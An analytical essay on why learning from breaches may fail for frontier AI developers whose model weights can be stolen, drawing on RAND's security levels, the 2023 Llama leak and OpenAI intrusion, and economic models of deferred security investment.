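# Why learning from breaches fails when stolen AI model weights cannot be recovered

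## What is breach-driven learning, and what does it assume?

Breach-driven learning means raising security spending and changing security habits mainly in response to a breach one has suffered. Many organisations came to take computer security seriously this way. Managers underestimate a threat, or recognise it but cannot get money to counter it. An attacker then gets in, investigators find out which defence failed, and the organisation spends and reforms more willingly than before. Sony and the American retailer Target are familiar corporate examples.

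Breach-driven learning now matters for frontier developers, the small group of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies hold much of what they have built in files of numbers called model weights, and a thief who copies those files once can keep them. Whether a frontier developer can safely learn about security from breaches, as a retailer does, depends on the conditions under which that approach works.

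Organisations often improve their security after a breach. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 61% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year had done something to prevent another, most often retraining staff or making technical changes. The figure was 83% among those whose worst incident had a material outcome, such as lost money or files. One charity told the interviewers that after a breach everybody asks why nobody prevented it, and the answer is that staff wanted to but did not have the funding at the time.

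Records of installed security products are better evidence than surveys, which record what people say they did. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack (one in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment) in 2019 or 2020. It paired each with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not had such an attack, and compared the two groups in 2018 and 2022. The main measure was how many of five basic security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) a firm's products covered. The average rose from 1.54 to 2.42 among the attacked firms and from 1.51 to 1.93 among the others. The difference between those gains, about 0.47 of a function, is the estimated effect of having been attacked. So the victims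 did learn, but on average they still covered fewer than half of the five functions.

A breach can also make an organisation more cautious about change of any kind. In *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, Wang, Peng and colleagues call this reaction "threat rigidity" and describe it, alongside learning from failure, as a tendency of organisations that have just been harmed. Learning late also tends to cost more. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson summarises a five-year study of 2,386 US hospitals. Proactive investment, made before an attack succeeded, was associated with lower rates of security failure than reactive investment, made after one, and was more cost-effective. Hospitals that learned late could still use the lesson to protect the next year's patient records.

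### What a thief of model weights gets

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its job well, and the finished numbers are called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. The word "theft" is slightly misleading because the owner still has the original.

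*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, argues that weights attract thieves because so much expensive work ends up in one place. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand years of processor time, at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Both models are now several generations old. A thief who takes the file doesn't need the processors, training data and engineers' accumulated techniques that a rival would need to reproduce such a model.

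Frontier model weights run to terabytes, and RAND says this size helps defenders because that much data is hard to move unnoticed. A model's architecture, the design that exists before training starts, is far smaller. An engineer can memorize it and take it elsewhere, but it can't run without the weights.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. In practice, the thief must also write or obtain software that spreads a model of this size over many chips, and keep it running. A lone hobbyist with several terabytes of stolen weights would struggle to do this, but a state or a large technology company already has the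 chips and engineers.

A thief of that kind can benefit quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, points out that anyone who holds a frontier model's weight file can run the model and train it further for new purposes without first doing any research. The file does not include the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions.

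### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer protects its weights depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 report therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
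| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and much better access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
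| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim this. The step from SL4 to SL5 is also by far the largest in absolute terms, from thwarting an operation that costs $10 million to thwarting one that costs $1 billion.

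The RAND team built the scale from the attacker's perspective, first defining the five classes and then collecting 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment, reading signals that leak from hardware, and armed break-in. The team included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

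The team then worked with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier developers, to score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic protections. They placed each defensive measure in the lowest level at which the attack it guards against became feasible, then adjusted the placements after further rounds of comment. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to at least one of the two strongest, so a company can defend itself well against criminals and still have no defense against these vectors.

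RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5, the highest level, also requires weights not in production use to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

The lower levels of the scale deserve more trust than the upper ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement about attacks that few people have seen.

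### Four assumptions

A retailer that suffers a breach, reforms and does better next time relies on four things being true:

1. It survives the first loss.
2. Something of value remains to protect afterwards.
3. Somebody notices the breach and works out how it happened.
4. Better defences can be in place before the next serious attack.

Organisations usually survive ordinary breaches. When the UK government asked businesses what their most disruptive breach of the year had cost, the median answer was £0, and the figure for the top 5% of cases was £4,000. Those figures include many small firms and many unsuccessful phishing emails. IBM (2026), whose yearly study covers organisations with more serious breaches, put the global average cost at $4.99 million, which a large company can usually afford. Investors can also be forgiving. NTU (2026), the Singapore university, describes a study of 485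 breach announcements by listed US companies in which firms with more favourable press coverage of their security improvements had lower firm-specific risk over the following six months. But evidence about learning comes from survivors. Hajizada and colleagues compared firms present in both 2018 and 2022, so their comparison excluded any firm that attackers had put out of business.

A frontier developer would probably also survive the theft of its weights, since it would keep its own copy, its staff and its customers. But much of the damage could fall on people outside the company. RAND argues for protecting weights partly because future models may matter for national security.

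Breach-driven learning requires that something remain to protect, and this is where weights differ most obviously from the assets in the usual stories. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, and a retailer will have new customers next year whose data it can guard better. An organisation's second chance is the value it can still protect better after its first breach, so the loss is final when little or nothing of the same asset is left to protect.

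A developer that has lost a set of weights gets a second chance mainly with the models it has yet to train and the know-how behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model, because a thief can use them in one generation of models after another. On that view, a developer still has plenty to defend after its weights leak. However, the researchers note in a footnote that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so the thief may also have gained part of that know-how.

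Breach-driven learning also assumes that somebody notices the breach. The UK figures cover only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report, and according to the survey, others stay hidden. The problem is worse with stronger attackers. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer that doesn't know its weights were stolen can't learn from the theft. The developer also has to find out how the breach happened. If it finds its weights on a public website but has no idea how they got there, it knows it should spend money on security but not which defences to spend it on.

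Finally, breach-driven learning assumes that there is time to build better defences after a breach, but the defences that would stop a determined state are the hardest to build quickly. The firms that Hajizada and colleagues studied bought firewalls and identity-management software from established vendors. The security in the upper half of RAND's scale can't be bought that way. RAND wrote that some of what SL5 requires, including changes to how companies build data centres, could take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting insights at the highest levels also takes long preparation, because it requires specially built facilities and vetted staff. They advise any organisation that may one day need such protection to start planning now.

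### Whose breach, and how much it matters

Organisations can also learn from breaches at other organisations. After criminals broke into Target, 61% of organisations in a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, raised their security budgets in 2014, by 34% on average, according to Dark Reading's *Security Budgets Going Up, Thanks To Mega-Breaches*. A warning may have the same effect without a breach. IBM reports that 64% of the breached organisations in its 2026 study planned to spend more on security because of their breach. In a follow-up survey, 85% planned to spend more after hearing what the newest AI models could do in cyberattacks. These are plans, and every organisation in the follow-up had recently had a breach of its own, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the warning. It does suggest that an organisation's own breach is only one of the things that lead it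 to spend more on security. If frontier developers learn from each other in this way, the rest of the industry could still improve its security after one company permanently loses control of its weights.

People also disagree about whether weights deserve this much concern. IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal by people behind the RAND scale for a national sprint to reach SL5, on the grounds that AI systems are strategic assets that hostile states will try to steal. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and RAND acknowledges that guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it a "highly contested" question whether the spread of broad improvements in AI capability helps or harms society overall.

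The dispute bears on how harmful it would be to wait for a breach. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A developer deciding how much to spend on security before any theft faces a similar choice. If competitors already publish comparable models for free, the developer loses little by waiting. The objection to breach-driven learning applies to models whose theft would do serious and lasting damage, and it gets stronger as models become more capable.

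## What did Meta and OpenAI do after their incidents of 2023?

In early 2023, copies of Meta's language model LLaMA spread across the internet although Meta had meant to restrict access, and an outsider read internal discussions among OpenAI's staff. Neither incident was a theft of frontier weights, but both companies learned that their controls could fail. Their responses are some of the little direct evidence of how AI developers react to their own security failures.

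### The Llama leak

Meta announced LLaMA (later spelled Llama) on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta described the release as part of its commitment to open science and argued that researchers could not properly understand large models, or fix their faults, while so few people had full access to them. However, the licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta approved applicants case by case. Those it approved received the weights themselves.

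This arrangement depended on every recipient keeping the files private. A licence can forbid researchers to share a file but cannot stop them from copying it. The files were also fairly easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop and is far smaller than frontier weights.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the model on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers without a central server. The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model that anyone could download. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and one person asked Meta's researchers to add it to their page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

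From 6 March, Meta tried to limit the spread with takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a request to GitHub in which Meta called a user's copy an unauthorized distribution and a copyright infringement. That copy went offline, but a torrent has no single host to send a takedown request to, and people kept sharing the model. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Within days, Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

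Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. His criticism could support either much tighter control next time or dropping the restrictions altogether.

In a letter of 6 June 2023 to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley pressed the company on what it had learned (U.S. Senate, 2023). They blamed the design of the release for the model's spread, which they called regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta "should have known" it would happen, given how little protection the company seemed to have built in. They accepted that open access can help researchers find and fix flaws, but asked whether Meta had changed its policies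 on sharing models as a result, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through Meta's own systems. Access through Meta's systems would have prevented researchers from leaking the weights, since a researcher who only sends queries to a model never holds its weights.

VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let almost anyone download the weights and use them commercially.

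So Meta gave up control of this line of models, but it is much less clear that the leak was the reason. Before the leak, Zuckerberg had written that Meta was "committed to this open model of research" (BigDATAwire, *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers*, 2023). Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models in the same way, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. This suggests that Meta already leaned towards open release.

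On the other hand, in February Meta had offered the model only to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence, and the July licence was much less restrictive. The leak may have made that step easier. Once the first model was public, Meta could see what outsiders did with it and had less control left to lose. This is a guess about motive, and a company already heading for open release might have done the same without a leak.

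After the Llama leak, Meta stopped trying to keep its weights secret rather than protecting its next ones better. A developer can do that only if it can accept others having its weights, so we can learn little from the leak about a company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret, or whose models could do serious harm in the wrong hands.

Meta still supported protecting model weights in general. On 21 July, three days after releasing Llama 2, it joined OpenAI and five other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), these included treating model weights as core intellectual property. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* words the commitment more narrowly, as investing in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights".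 The commitment did not stop a company from choosing to release a model, so it was compatible with Meta's release of Llama 2.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident was closer to an ordinary hack. Early in 2023 an outsider got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement body. The New York Times broke the story about fifteen months later, on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the same article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

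Those two people said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, so there is no sign that the hacker obtained any weights. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI also said the hacker had not accessed source code or customer data.

The value of the stolen discussions is hard to judge, because engineers talking about a design may reveal an important idea in one sentence or may discuss only routine bugs. If the discussions revealed the kind of algorithmic insight that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want protected, the loss was still serious.

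According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article, executives did not announce the incident because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security that would call for an announcement, since they thought a private person was behind the intrusion and knew of nothing linking that person to another country's government.

The first reason makes sense for a typical data breach, where disclosure is mainly meant to help customers protect themselves, for instance by changing their passwords. It is weaker when the stolen material is technical know-how, because other developers would benefit most from a warning. As for the second reason, a private individual can sell what they have copied, possibly to a government. The executives may well have been right about who the hacker was, but they passed up a chance to check by not going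 to the FBI.

OpenAI could learn from the intrusion. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), a spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and continued to invest in security. Other developers with similar internal forums had no public account to learn from for more than a year, and even then OpenAI's statement did not identify which defence had failed.

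### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The Times article also linked the intrusion to a dispute inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the company's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024.

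In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview published on 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wrote the memo in 2023 because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to protect its weights and key algorithmic secrets. He first showed it to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said that the board pressed management about security, that management was unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

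He said that when OpenAI dismissed him months later, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired instead of warned again. The main charge was leaking, because he had shared a document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers. He said this was normal practice at the time. OpenAI objected to a line in the document about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027–2028.

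OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the employee's concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with how he had described its security. Accounts also differ on who received the alleged leak. The employee mentioned only researchers, but *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists.

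Both sides had an interest in their own version. Aschenbrenner had lost his job and was starting an investment firm, while OpenAI had its reputation to protect. Aschenbrenner also said he had turned down close to a million dollars in equity because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it. That makes it somewhat more likely that he believed his account, but not that he was right about OpenAI's motives.

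The dates don't match either. Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined, but Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened while he was an employee. He was part of the original superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, three months after the all-hands meeting about the forum. Either he meant a second incident, about which he gave no details, or somebody has the order of events wrong. According to a footnote to the interview transcript, an earlier link in the text pointed to the wrong incident, but the footnote doesn't identify the right one.

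Citing the memo as a result of the forum intrusion would therefore be risky. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, some incident gave the board a reason to ask harder questions, which is how breach-driven learning is supposed to begin. But he also told Patel that management would call security its first priority and then fail to prioritise it when it required serious resources or trade-offs. By his account, the board's attention was not enough to get security the resources he thought it needed.

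### OpenAI's security announcements up to the end of 2024

OpenAI announced a number of security steps after the intrusion:

- **11 April 2023.** OpenAI (2023) launched a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its systems.
- **21 July 2023.** It made the White House commitment to protect unreleased weights, along with the six other companies.
- **26 October 2023.** It reported on its progress and described work on a Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, as summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023). The framework followed in December.
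- **3 May 2024.** In OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), the company proposed six measures for the industry. They included AI chips that would let weights stay encrypted until a chip loads them, and stricter physical security at data centres.
- **28 May 2024.** The board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. OpenAI (2024) said it would also consult outside experts, including former cybersecurity officials.
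- **5 June 2024.** OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the protections around its research computers. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, and the network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations.
- **13 June 2024.** OpenAI (2024) appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, to its board.
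- **16 September 2024.** In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board. It also said it was working on dividing up information more strictly inside the company and on hiring more round-the-clock security staff. It was considering a centre where AI companies could share information about threats.

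Some of these were changes in practice and some were proposals. The June post covers systems already in use. OpenAI said it had hired a security consultancy and used its own red team to stage attacks on these systems to find weaknesses. The May post is largely about technology that did not yet work well enough. In it, OpenAI wrote that encrypted computing on AI chips was still immature and that its success was "far from given".

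OpenAI directly tied only one step to the intrusion, the repair it mentioned to Jackson. It did not mention the intrusion in its posts of May, June and September 2024, and it gave other reasons for its actions. When it announced the new committee, it said it had begun training its next frontier model. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed its spending on cybersecurity and insider threats as progress on its voluntary commitments. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

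The timing does not show whether the intrusion prompted these measures. OpenAI launched the bug bounty in the same month as the all-hands meeting, but such a programme takes time to prepare and may already have been under way. The announcements of May and June 2024 came more than a year after the intrusion and before the Times story, so they look like neither an emergency repair nor a response to bad publicity.

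The September plan to divide up information is the best match for the intrusion. If employees can read only what they need for their work, a hacker who gets into one person's account also sees less. OpenAI announced the plan about ten weeks after the Times story. But the committee had started its review in May, and many large companies divide up information like this without having had such a breach. The intrusion may have contributed to the plan, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

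Other AI developers offer a rough comparison with OpenAI, though not as good a one as the matched firms in the ransomware study by Hajizada and colleagues. Six of them made the same commitments as OpenAI in July 2023. By mid-2024 the Times was describing OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as locking down their technical operations, although no similar intrusion at Anthropic had come to light. If companies without a known breach were also tightening security, more capable models and government pressure probably explain at least part of what OpenAI did.

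The stakes were also fairly low at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else got hold of the company's latest technology. A developer that believes this has little reason to overhaul its security after losing some internal discussions. It might react much more strongly to a break-in that threatened a dangerous model, but we can't know from these two incidents whether it would. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI also still had sole control of its weights when it fixed the flaw, unlike the victim of a completed theft.

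## When is it rational to wait for a breach before investing?

An organisation that spends little on security until it suffers a breach may have made a reasonable calculation, though it may also be careless. Money spent on security can't be spent on research or new products. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) told a subcommittee of the US Congress that security spending pays off mainly through losses that never happen, which nobody can observe. The better an organisation's security is, the less evidence it has that the money was well spent. Gordon mentions "wait-and-see" as one response, in which an organisation puts off some of the spending until the threat is clearer.

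Economists and computer scientists have modeled when it is rational to wait for a breach before investing in security. Three of these models provide the best argument for learning from breaches, and they also show what that argument depends on.

### Waiting as an option

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. A company that could buy a defence either now or next month holds such an option, which is worth something if the company will know more next month. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied this idea to security spending in 2003, using an invented company. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats the example in full.

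The company has budgeted $2.5 million for a year of security. It will spend $1.5 million of that on basics such as firewalls and staff training, which nobody proposes to delay. The head of security wants to spend the other $1 million on a specialist consultancy, which charges the full fee even for part of a year and gives no refunds. The consultancy would prevent breaches that cost either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. The company thinks the two figures are equally likely, and after one month it will know which is right.

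If the company hires the consultancy at once, it expects to save $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year, which leaves an expected gain of $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month and learns that the higher figure is right, it can hire the consultancy for the remaining 11 months and gain $1.2 million after the fee. If the lower figure is right, 11 months of protection would save only $440,000, which is less than the fee, so the company doesn't hire the consultancy. The expected gain from waiting is therefore half of $1.2 million, or $600,000, which is $160,000 more than the expected gain from hiring at once.

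The $160,000 is the value of the information the company gains by waiting, $260,000, minus the average cost of waiting, $100,000. Hiring at once would waste $520,000 if the threat turned out to be minor, and there is an even chance of that, so waiting saves $260,000 on average. If the threat is serious, the company goes one month without protection and loses $200,000, which at even odds is an average cost of $100,000.

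Waiting is worth more when the company is less sure of the threat and when it can't get its money back. A company would hire the consultancy immediately if it knew the threat was serious or could cancel after a month for a full refund. Gordon and colleagues also show that information from other firms can reduce the uncertainty enough to make early investment worthwhile. In this example, the company can't undo its spending, but its losses are temporary. A bad month costs $200,000, and the company then has 11 more months to protect.

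Gordon and colleagues also explain why people inside a company may disagree about waiting. It can be sensible for the head of security, who will take the blame for a breach, to want to hire the consultancy now, and for the finance chief, who has other uses for the money, to want to wait.

Target's response to its 2013 breach fits this account. The retailer told investors it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers. It had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security in the years before the breach, so it had put off one defence rather than security as a whole. Gordon and colleagues found the same sharp rise in spending in their case studies of Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. They also found that major breaches often hurt a firm's earnings that year but usually did little lasting financial damage. They chose these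 firms because each had suffered a major breach, so we can't judge from these cases whether waiting was a good decision on average.

### Letting attackers find the weakest link

Unlike the invented company, which had one decision to make, real defenders face many possible attacks and often don't know which is easiest to carry out. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model of this problem, the iterated weakest link, which they had presented in full at a workshop the year before.

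A defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns a 5% return. It faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each one after that to cost $1,000 more. In each round, the defender decides which threats to guard against. The attacker then carries out the cheapest attack still open, but only if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset's value.

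The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only estimates. Böhme and Moore measure the defender's uncertainty with a number, sigma. When sigma is zero, the estimates are exact. As sigma rises, the true costs differ more from the estimates, so the attack that the defender ranked fourth easiest may be the easiest one left.

They then compare a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing attacks. The return in the table is the loss that security prevents minus the cost of security, as a percentage of that cost.

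| Uncertainty (sigma) | One chance: defences | One chance: rounds with an attack | One chance: return | Can adapt: defences at the start | Can adapt: rounds with an attack | Can adapt: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

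With exact estimates, both defenders buy the same 11 defences and nobody attacks. This makes sense if the attacker gains what the defender loses, because 11 of the 25 attacks cost $25,000 or less.

With a little uncertainty, the two defenders choose differently. The defender with only one chance buys 12 defences as a precaution, while the one who can adapt starts with nine. The adaptive defender suffers more than twice as many attacks but gets a much better return. We calculate from the published percentages that the cautious defender spends about $18,600 a round on security and the adaptive one about $15,400. The adaptive defender is better off overall because it saves about $3,200 a round on defences and loses only about $900 more to attacks.

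In this model, a defender that can invest only once buys no defences when uncertainty is high, because it can't tell which are worth buying. An adaptive defender always buys at least a few at the start, then learns from attacks which others it needs. The chance to react later therefore leads to more security.

Böhme and Moore illustrate this with British payment cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as expected. But the banks did not foresee how quickly criminals would switch to cloning cards for use at foreign cash machines and to fraud on purchases that don't require presenting a card. Many banks then gave customers devices that check a PIN for online payments. A bank that had tried to block every kind of fraud from the start might have spent a lot on defences against crimes that few people would have attempted.

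A frontier developer could make a similar argument. Its uncertainty is high, since even RAND's experts could not agree on what would stop the most capable attackers. By this model's logic, the developer should defend first against the cheapest attacks and put off defending against some of the expensive ones until it learns which of them matter.

The model is less clear about whether to postpone defences with high fixed costs, such as specially built facilities. Böhme and Moore found that at moderate uncertainty, unrecoverable costs lead a defender to buy more protection at the start, whereas in the consultancy example an unrecoverable fee was a reason to wait. So we can't assume that expensive, permanent defences are always the ones to postpone.

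The argument also depends on each loss being small. Forty successful attacks would cost the defender as much as the asset is worth, and the asset is still there after each one. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own costs. They note that governments may need to step in when weak security harms other people, even if waiting is best for the company.

### Moving the budget to where attackers strike

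Böhme and Moore's defender starts with a rough ranking of the threats, but the defender in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) starts with no knowledge of the system's weaknesses. The paper proves that, by reacting to attacks in the right way, this defender can eventually do almost as well as one who knew every weakness from the start and chose the best fixed defence.

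Barth and colleagues represent an organisation's systems as an attack graph, a map of points joined by arrows. A point might be control of a web server, or of the customer database behind it. An arrow is a step an attacker can take from one point to another. An attack is a path along the arrows, and the attacker collects a reward at each point it reaches. The defender divides a fixed budget among the arrows, and the more money it puts on an arrow, the more the attacker has to pay to use it. Some arrows need more money than others for the same effect, which Barth and colleagues compare to blocking a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks to reach the same height.

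In each round, the defender sets its budget, and then the attacker chooses a path, knowing exactly how that budget is allocated. The defender sees which path the attacker took and adjusts the budget for the next round.

The defender gives each arrow a weight, multiplies that weight whenever an attacker uses the arrow, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose each use doubles the weight, and attackers have used one arrow three times and another once. If the two are equally easy to defend, their weights are 8 and 2, so they get 80% and 20% of the budget. An arrow that nobody has used gets nothing. Barth and colleagues make the multiplier smaller as the rounds go by, so that a defender with a long record of attacks doesn't overreact to the latest one. They agree with critics that chasing the most recent bug is probably a poor strategy.

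Their main theorem limits how much better an attacker can do against this rule than against the best fixed defence. Let B be the defender's budget, E the number of arrows and T the number of rounds. In the simple case where every arrow is as easy to defend as the model allows, the attacker's extra profit per round is on average at most:

B × ( √(ln E ÷ 2T) + (ln E + 1) ÷ T )

For a graph with 100 arrows, this is about seven times the whole budget after one round, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to about 21% of the budget after 100 rounds, 5% after 1,000 and less than 2% after 10,000.

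Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return on attack, meaning the reward divided by the cost, but this guarantee can take far longer to apply. With the same 100 arrows and two ways into the system, their formula gives about 6,200 rounds before the defender can guarantee that the attacker's return is at most twice what it would be under the best fixed defence. Guaranteeing that it is at most 10% higher takes about 190,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures, and a real defender might do well much sooner. Even so, the theorem is much more useful to a bank that sees attempted fraud every day than to a company worried about one serious theft.

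The theorem compares how much attacks cost the attacker under each defence. Both defences face the same series of attacks, so the attacker's rewards are the same and cancel out. The theorem puts no limit on what the defender loses. That suits Barth and colleagues' aim of making attacks so unrewarding that attackers give up or go elsewhere. But their defender spends nothing on an arrow until somebody has used it, so the first attack costs the attacker nothing.

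Reacting can also be better than planning ahead when an attacker wants only one of many similar targets and the defender doesn't know which. A defender who plans ahead has to spread its budget thinly over all of them, while one who responds to attacks soon learns where to concentrate it. Barth and colleagues give the example of a software company that finds five equally serious flaws in a product. If attackers are exploiting only one of them, that one probably deserves the most work.

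They require that no single attack be catastrophic, meaning that the defender can survive a number of attacks. The budget must be "liquid", so that the defender can move money and staff between tasks without penalty. The defender must also be able to observe past attacks, for example with intrusion-detection software. They write that reacting is a poor way to defend against catastrophic attacks because the defender has no "next round" in which to use what it has learned.

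### What happened in hospitals and companies

Waiting can pay in the models, but they don't establish whether it does in practice. The best direct evidence is the study of US healthcare that Johnson summarised. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) gives its detailed results. The data run from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

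Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers organisations' rate of security failures. In one version, they measured investment by estimating what each organisation's security products cost, taking its size into account. Each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. For reactive investment the figure was 0.2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to Temple University's summary, organisations that invested proactively also had smaller breaches and spent less on notifying the people affected.

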